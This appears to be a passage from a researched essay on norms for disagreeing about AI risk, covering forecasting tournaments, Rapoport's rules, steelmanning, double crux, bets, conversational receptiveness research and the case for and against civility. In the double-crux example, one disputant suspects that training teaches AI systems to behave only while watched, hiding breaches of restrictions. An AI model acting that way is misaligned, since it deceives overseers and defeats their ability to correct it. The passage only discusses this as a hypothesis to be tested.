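| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters by more. For someone who had considered the two groups equally good judges of AI progress, the Olympiad result alone would justify about 79 per cent confidence in the experts (8.6 / (8.6 + 2.3)). It would be wrong to multiply all four results together, because they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models and so are not independent.

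Across all the questions that had come due, on AI and other subjects, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, so the results do not show that the more worried group was right. Both groups overestimated progress in some climate technologies, such as capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The institute also found no relationship between individuals' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of extinction risk.

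The results on AI should still make some sceptics reconsider. A superforecaster who gave the Olympiad medal a 2.3 per cent chance has reason to ask whether he also underestimated the pace of other AI progress. He should be more worried about extinction if he was relying on decades of gradual progress, but the medal gives him little reason to change his mind if he doubted that a very capable machine would want to kill people, or could. Most of the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration had already accepted that AI would outperform people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100, and they still put the risk at about one in 800.

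## Proposed norms for disagreeing, and how well each is supported

The 22 people who argued about AI for eight weeks in 2023 learned to describe each other's views accurately but still disagreed. A rule for arguing can therefore be useful even if it never produces agreement. Philosophers, economists and bloggers have proposed many such rules, mostly based on experience, and psychologists have tested only a few.

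### Restating the opponent's view

The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted a cure for caricature. In a passage reprinted by Farnam Street, he says that critics become so sure their opponent is confused that they read him uncharitably and attack an easy target with no bearing on the real issue. His cure was a set of rules he credited to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. As The Marginalian's *How to Criticize with Kindness* (2014) lists them, a critic should:

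1. restate the opponent's position so well that he says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way";
2. list the points on which they agree, especially unusual ones;
3. mention anything he has learned from the opponent;
4. only then begin to criticise.

According to LSE's *Rapoport's Rules for critically handling literature and reviewing articles* (2017), Dennett reconstructed these rules from memory, and Rapoport never wrote them down in this form. In his 1960 book *Fights, Games, and Debates*, Rapoport set critics a harder task, which was to restate a view and then look for the conditions under which it is true. For instance, Steven Pinker's claim that intelligent machines need not want power is true of a machine that wants only what its designers intended. A critic who starts there can go straight to the real dispute, which is whether designers can build such a machine.

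The economist Robin Hanson did not follow the first rule when he summed up the AI dispute on his blog, Overcoming Bias. His best explanation was that some people "other" the AIs more, meaning they treat them as outsiders. One reader replied that this misdescribed Hanson's opponents, who worry because possible AI minds vary far more than human ones. Another scolded him for "psychologizing" legitimate concerns. A third suggested that Hanson expects future AIs to have values of their own while his opponents expect mindless optimisers with none, which was more useful because both sides could say whether it was right.

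Nobody seems to have tested the four rules as a set, but one experiment comes close to testing the first. In 2012 Emile Bruneau and Rebecca Saxe had Palestinians and Mexican immigrants describe their difficulties to an Israeli or a white American, who then summarised what they had said. Being heard improved the Palestinians' and Mexican immigrants' attitudes to the other group. Israelis and white Americans gained more from listening than from being heard. If this applies to debates about AI, an executive should restate his critic's view before asking the critic to do the same.

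The best objection to Rapoport's first rule is the effort it takes. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, says that writers almost never follow the rule and that it may often not be worth the trouble, although it helps readers who want a quick impression of a debate. Even Rapoport seems to have found it hard. A scholar whose work he had criticised complained, in *Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper* (1961), of a "wide discrepancy" between Rapoport's precepts and his practice.

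### Steelmanning

Someone who steelmans an argument answers its strongest version, even if their opponent never gave it. This is meant to stop people dismissing a conclusion because somebody defended it badly. If a campaigner says that AI will kill us because it will hate us, a steelmanner sets aside the claim about hatred and answers the stronger argument that power is useful for almost any goal.

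The usual complaint about steelmanning is that it leads people to argue against a view their opponent doesn't hold. Suppose a present-harms critic says that talk of extinction lets a few companies decide what counts as a danger. An AI researcher restates this as a claim about research budgets, thinking he has made the argument stronger, and shows that the budgets have grown. He has dropped the part about who decides, which was what the critic cared about. Rob Bensinger argued on LessWrong in 2022 that steelmanning is useful for finding good ideas but that in conversation people should usually try to understand the view their opponent holds. Eliezer Yudkowsky likewise told Lex Fridman in 2023 that he wanted people to understand him, not to steelman him.

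There is no good experimental evidence either way. A writer can avoid most of the trouble by labelling the two versions, first answering what the opponent said and then stating what a stronger argument would be.

### The ideological Turing test

The economist Paul Krugman once said that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the reverse. Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, proposed a test of this claim in Bet On It's *The Ideological Turing Test*. He offers to join a chat room with five liberals who have doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and vote on which one is the impostor. Krugman would then do the same among libertarians. If readers couldn't tell Caplan from the real liberals, he would get about a sixth of the votes, so a share near that would be a good result for him.

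The test is meant to identify people who only think they understand the other side. Caplan calls the ability to pass "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom", but it may instead reflect where someone lives and works. He points out that economics students at Princeton have to learn Keynesian arguments and can graduate without learning libertarian ones. Readers commenting on Econlib (2013) suggested that conservatives know progressive opinions because the media are full of them. A sceptic in San Francisco whose friends talk about superintelligence every weekend would have the same advantage.

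In a related study from 2012, Jesse Graham, Brian Nosek and Jonathan Haidt had more than 2,000 Americans answer questions about morality as themselves, as a typical liberal and as a typical conservative. Participants of all political leanings exaggerated the differences between the two groups, and liberals were the least accurate, so Krugman seems to have been wrong. But predicting an average opponent's questionnaire answers is easier than arguing as that opponent would.

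People should also let others judge whether they pass an ideological Turing test. In the list of segments for his debate with Steven Balik, Shapira says that he passes. Under Caplan's rules, people who share Balik's views would decide that, without knowing who was speaking.

### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a method called double crux. Two people who disagree about claim A look for a claim B that is a crux for both, meaning that each would accept A if B were true and reject A if B were false. They make the disagreement specific, compare their cruxes, check that changing their minds about B would change their minds about A, and repeat the process on B if they still can't test B. This should save people from spending ten minutes proving something their opponent would have granted.

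One reader objected that a B with these properties is logically equivalent to A, and so can't explain anything. They are equivalent, but one of two equivalent claims may be much easier to check than the other.

Suppose Clara puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent and David puts it at 0.12 per cent. Clara might begin by saying that AI systems will get out of control. David might reply that some already have and that the companies fixed them, then ask what would make her worry less.

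"If the fixes lasted," says Clara. "I think training mostly teaches a system to behave while somebody is watching."

David is surprised, because lasting fixes are the main reason he isn't worried. "If companies kept saying they had cured a model," he says, "and it turned out each time that they had only taught it to hide, I'd be a good deal more worried than I am."

Their B, that training stops AI systems from breaking out of their restrictions, is still too vague to check. David wants to leave out trivial lapses, and Clara doesn't trust companies to test themselves. After some negotiation, they write down a question about the next ten cases in which a leading developer says it has trained a serious breach of this kind out of a model. In how many will outside testers, using situations the developer has not seen, find the behaviour again within a year? Three or fewer will count for David,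 seven or more for Clara, and anything in between for neither.

Clara says her estimate would fall to 13 per cent if David won and rise to 23 per cent if she won. David says his would fall to 0.05 per cent if he won and rise to 0.75 per cent, six times its current level, if Clara won. They would still be very far apart, but both now know which test reports to read.

In *Double Crux*, the chapter on the method in CFAR's handbook, Sabien labels its status "Preliminary/tentative". The evidence comes from workshops and amateurs. A group in Chicago reported moderate success with a first attempt that lasted about 15 minutes before most of the conversations broke down. Dan, a CFAR staff member, gave examples of disputes that suit the method, such as two founders deciding what their start-up should work on. The pairs in his examples already shared most of their assumptions, whereas Clara and David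 may not even agree on how far to trust a long argument. Many people also hold a belief for, say, eight reasons, any five of which would be enough, so no single reason is a crux. The eight-week project found mostly weak cruxes, as one would expect if many beliefs are held this way.

### Bets and published forecasts

The economist Alex Tabarrok called a bet "a tax on bullshit", because people who have to pay for being wrong will think harder about what they mean. In January 2023, just after ChatGPT got a D, Bryan Caplan bet the researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get As on five of six of his economics exams by early 2029. Within about three months GPT-4 got an A, and Caplan wrote that after decades of people crying wolf, GPT-4 was the wolf. A sceptic who hadn't bet could have dismissed the result by deciding that exams didn't matter.

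Someone who bets on human extinction cannot collect if they win. Caplan and Yudkowsky avoided this problem in 2017 by having Caplan pay Yudkowsky $100 at once. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. If the world survives, Yudkowsky will have borrowed $100 for 13 years at about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation. Somebody short of money might accept those terms without fearing AI, so a bet like this is weak evidence of what either man believes.

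A bet's wording can also make it hard to settle. In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet Pinker $400 that bioterrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event beginning by the end of 2020. Covid then killed millions of people, but the outcome of the bet depends on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, which experts still dispute.

People who cannot afford to bet can still publish a probability. Estimating probabilities accurately also seems to be a skill people can learn. In a four-year forecasting tournament run by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, a short training course improved forecasters' accuracy by roughly 6 to 11 per cent. Those forecasts concerned events within a year or so, however, and people cannot practise forecasting human extinction by checking their predictions against what happened.

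### Adversarial collaboration

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman disliked academic quarrels, in which each side publishes replies to the other and no one admits a mistake. He persuaded opponents to design studies with him instead, usually with a neutral referee. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising once their income reached about $75,000. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then went through Killingsworth's data with Barbara Mellers as referee, and in 2023 they jointly reported that happiness kept rising with income for most people but levelled off at about $100,000 for the unhappiest fifth.

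Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock want adversarial collaboration to become normal in the social sciences. In their version, opponents first state each other's positions to everyone's satisfaction. Then they agree on a test they both consider fair, say beforehand which results would count against them, and publish whatever they find. This prevents each camp from choosing methods likely to suit it.

The method is slow and requires willing opponents and relevant data. Kahneman had a large set of happiness ratings, but no such data exist for extinction. The method would still suit some smaller questions in the AI dispute very well. For example, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's experiments left open whether warnings of extinction divert money and laws from present harms. A critic who believes they do and a safety researcher who believes they don't could agree on which budgets to count before either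 has looked at them.

### Two lists from LessWrong

In early 2023 Duncan Sabien, who also wrote CFAR's account of double crux, published ten guidelines on LessWrong for what he called the basics of rationalist discourse. He asks writers to distinguish what they observed from what they inferred, say how confident they are, keep at least two explanations in mind, and hold themselves to the highest standard when describing what other people think and feel. Bensinger followed with his own list, which includes answering arguments with arguments and never with violence, being willing to discuss a claim apart from its possible implications, and showing basic goodwill.

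Following the guideline on claims about other people's thoughts and motives would have prevented many of the accusations in the AI dispute. Holly Elmore's remark that "the emperor knows he's not wearing clothes" violates it, as does Stephen Messer's claim that everyone who tells the extinction story is selling something. Bensinger's own complaint in 2026 about a cluster of people who hide their fears is nearly as bad by this standard.

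These lists are based on their writers' long experience of online arguments, not on any trial. Zack Davis, another LessWrong writer, criticized Sabien's advice that people should aim to converge on the truth together. Davis thought they should simply aim at the truth, because people trying to converge may start to treat agreement as success. That danger is greatest in a forum where most members already agree, and LessWrong is quite close to that on AI risk.

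### A recipe that psychologists have tested

Conversational receptiveness means using words that show an opponent you are thinking about their view. In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) trained software to recognise such words and applied it to online discussions between government executives who disagreed. Partners rated executives with higher scores as better teammates and advisers, but the executives' own ratings of their receptiveness did not predict how partners saw them. Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptively were less likely to suffer personal attacks. The researchers then turned the results into a recipe, whose main ingredients, according to a Northwestern University summary, are acknowledging what the other person said ("I understand that…"), hedging, and using fewer words like "not". According to a Harvard Kennedy School slide, people told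 merely to sound receptive fall back on politeness and formality, which are the wrong cues.

*Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* reports larger tests. In one, 729 Americans replied to a political statement from the other side, about half of them after learning the recipe. More than 2,300 people from that side then rated the writers on trustworthiness, reasonableness, likeability and whether they would want to deal with them again. Trained writers scored 3.07 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.52 for untrained writers. Opinions of the writer's whole political group hardly moved, at 2.25 compared with 2.17.

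The readers also replied more receptively to trained writers, though their language changed only about a seventh as much as training had changed the writers' language. People who later read those replies thought slightly better of those who wrote them. The effect thus lasted two turns of a conversation, but the experiments don't show whether it would last a week. The results count against the fear that opponents will take advantage of anyone who hedges.

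The studies also did not test whether anyone changed their mind about politics. Readers in the 2020 paper judged messages that followed the recipe to be more persuasive, but they may not have been persuaded themselves.

The software counts words like "because" and "therefore" against a writer, and Northwestern advises limiting them. This part of the recipe would do harm in an argument about AI, since a researcher who followed it could politely claim that a machine might seek power without explaining why. But those words accounted for less than 1 per cent of the training's effect on ratings of the writer, compared with 27 per cent for expressions of agreement, so a writer can express agreement and still give reasons.

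Francesca Gino, who co-wrote the 2020 receptiveness paper with four others, later faced an investigation over her data. According to *About 'Many Co-Authors'*, by Bazerman, Minson and colleagues, Harvard asked for the retraction of four articles she had co-written, not including the receptiveness paper, and she has denied wrongdoing. Readers may still reasonably rely more on the later experiments, which the researchers registered in advance.

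### Does less dislike mean better reasoning?

Jan Voelkel and colleagues ran the largest test of ways to make political opponents dislike each other less, published in *Science* in 2024. They picked 25 short treatments from 252 proposals by academics and campaigners, and tried them on 32,059 American partisans. Twenty-three reduced dislike of the other party, the best by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. The most effective treatments showed likeable people with different politics or stressed an identity both parties share. The effects were smaller two weeks later, but some were still detectable.

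The three main outcomes were dislike, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. None measured how well people reasoned, and treatments that reduced one did not always reduce the others. Only six treatments reduced support for undemocratic practices, and only five reduced support for violence. In earlier experiments with more than 8,000 people, Voelkel and colleagues had improved partisans' feelings towards each other without reliably changing their attitudes to democracy.

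A film of a worried researcher and a sceptic cooking dinner together might well make the two camps like each other more, but we have no evidence that it would help viewers understand instrumental convergence. Goodwill could still help indirectly if it keeps people talking long enough to hear each other's reasons.

### The case against civility

Powerful people can use rules about tone against people with less power. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google during a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. She says the company fired her, and the company says it accepted her resignation. She had sent colleagues an angry email, largely about how Google treated women and minorities, and a manager told her that parts of it were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". The email allowed the company to discuss her conduct instead of the paper.

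The philosopher Amia Srinivasan argues that anger can be a fitting response to injustice even when it does the angry person no good. If she is right, someone who tells victims to calm down is asking them to choose between responding fittingly and being heard. An illustrator whose work a company used without permission may face this choice, and so may a parent who believes that the same company is risking his children's lives.

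Civility can also protect people who evade questions. If a spokesman avoids a question by politely saying that his firm takes safety extremely seriously, a moderator who polices only tone will interrupt the critic who shouts at the spokesman for not answering.

The third danger is false balance, in which a host treats two views as equally well supported because both guests are courteous. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied 636 articles on global warming from leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002, and found that about 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes. People who manufacture doubt welcome such coverage. Researchers disagree so widely about extinction from AI that it is harder to say what the correct balance would be.

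These objections are strongest against rules that require people to be calm or deferential. Someone can be furious about what a company did, and say so, without expressing contempt for anyone. But the person who owns the forum or pays the salaries usually decides where anger ends and contempt begins, which is a good reason to forbid few things.

### Mere civility

The political theorist Teresa Bejan argues for a short list of norms in *Mere Civility* (2017). Her hero is Roger Williams, who founded Rhode Island in the 1630s as a refuge for people of any religion. Williams did not respect their religions, and he kept telling his neighbours that most of them were damned. In 1672 he rowed to Newport to debate the Quakers, argued with them for four days in all, and later published a book attacking them. He still thought the colony should leave them free to worship.

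Bejan takes from Williams the idea that civility can be a minimum, the grudging good behaviour that lets people go on living and arguing with those they can't stand. She contrasts this with Thomas Hobbes, who wanted people to keep quiet about divisive subjects, and John Locke, who came to expect sincere goodwill. A person can meet Williams's standard while thinking his opponent's view contemptible, as long as he keeps showing up to listen and answer.

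Williams's standard suits the AI dispute quite well, because people who think their opponents may get everybody killed can't honestly claim much respect for their opinion. Scott Alexander and Pinker both meet it. But it permits a great deal of abuse, which a graduate student on the receiving end may be less willing to tolerate than Williams is. It is a minimum standard for people who have already decided to stay in the debate.

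### Methods that favour the side that is right

In his 2017 essay "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons", Alexander distinguishes symmetric weapons, which work equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong, from asymmetric ones, which work better for people who are right. He counts violence, slick advertising and ridicule as symmetric, and careful argument as asymmetric, though only slightly and only when both sides cooperate. He thinks a side that relies on symmetric weapons has about an even chance of winning, whether or not it is right.

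A small improvement in each listener's judgment can make a majority much more likely to be right. Suppose an honest debate gives each of 1,001 listeners a 55 per cent chance of reaching the right answer, and they judge independently. The chance that a majority get it right is about 99.9 per cent. If mockery decides the matter instead, each listener has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and so does the majority, whatever the size of the audience. Real listeners copy one another, so the true benefit of honest debate is much smaller.

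The argument is attractive because a sceptic and a concerned person can both accept it without first settling who is right, since each expects to gain from a method that rewards the truth. Both can also use it to judge their own conduct. If an opponent could use the same sentence just as effectively against you, it does nothing to show which of you is right. "Moods with decimal points" applies to a very low p(doom) as well as a high one, whereas a list of a model's failures on a named test helps only someone whose claim it supports.

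However, people tend to think that whatever works for them is asymmetric. Argument is also slow, and a campaigner who believes the decision will come within two years may doubt that there is time for it.

### What high stakes change

A campaigner who thinks AI puts everyone's life at risk can reasonably skip some courtesies, such as opening with points of agreement. But he can be urgent without sneering, and the evidence that insults win people over is poor. If high stakes excused insults, they would also excuse his opponents' insults, because someone who expects a ban on AI to end in tyranny thinks the stakes are enormous too.

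High stakes make it more valuable to find out who is right. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, and strict controls would do 2 but halve the risk. A government thinks Clara's estimate of the risk, 20 per cent, and David's, 0.12 per cent, are equally likely to be correct. If it imposes the controls without knowing, it gains 8 units if Clara is right and loses 1.94 if David is, for an average gain of 3.03. If it could learn the answer first, it would impose them only if Clara were right, for an average gain of 4. Learning the answer is therefore worth 0.97 units, nearly half the harm done by the controls, and would be worth ten times as much if all the stakes were ten times larger. Politicians lose some of that value when experts' insults keep them from following the dispute.

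Urgency changes how long one should wait. The government in the example should impose the controls if it has to act today, and a researcher who has explained himself three times to someone who won't listen can reasonably talk to somebody else.

### Speakers, hosts and bystanders

Most of these norms are for speakers, who can restate, hedge, bet and admit points without anyone's permission, though doing so may hurt their reputation among their allies. Stanford GSB's *In a Polarized World, an Open Mind Can Hurt Your Reputation* describes studies by Hussein and Wheeler, who found that people admired members of their own party for engaging with a dissenting view from within the party but disapproved when those members engaged with the same view from someone in the other party. Safety researchers and sceptics who are generous to each other may therefore look disloyal to their own sides.

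Hosts can require debaters to be generous, so that nobody looks weak for it. A reader commenting on Econlib (2011) described a format used by the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. After each debater states his position, his opponent interviews him and must restate the position to his satisfaction. Audiences reportedly liked the format, though the reader could find few examples. In the same thread, the site's editor deleted remarks about other bloggers and reminded readers to address the content of the post. This is a good rule for hosts because it excludes polite smears as well as rude ones.

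Bystanders have the easiest job, and they have a good deal of influence because most insults are meant for them to hear. Singal rejects the "weirdo argument" and also warns bystanders not to treat Jensen Huang as neutral just because he is calm, since he runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips. A speaker is much more likely to listen to bystanders who agree with him than to his opponents, so they can also ask him to state the other side's argument, and think a little less of him if he can't.
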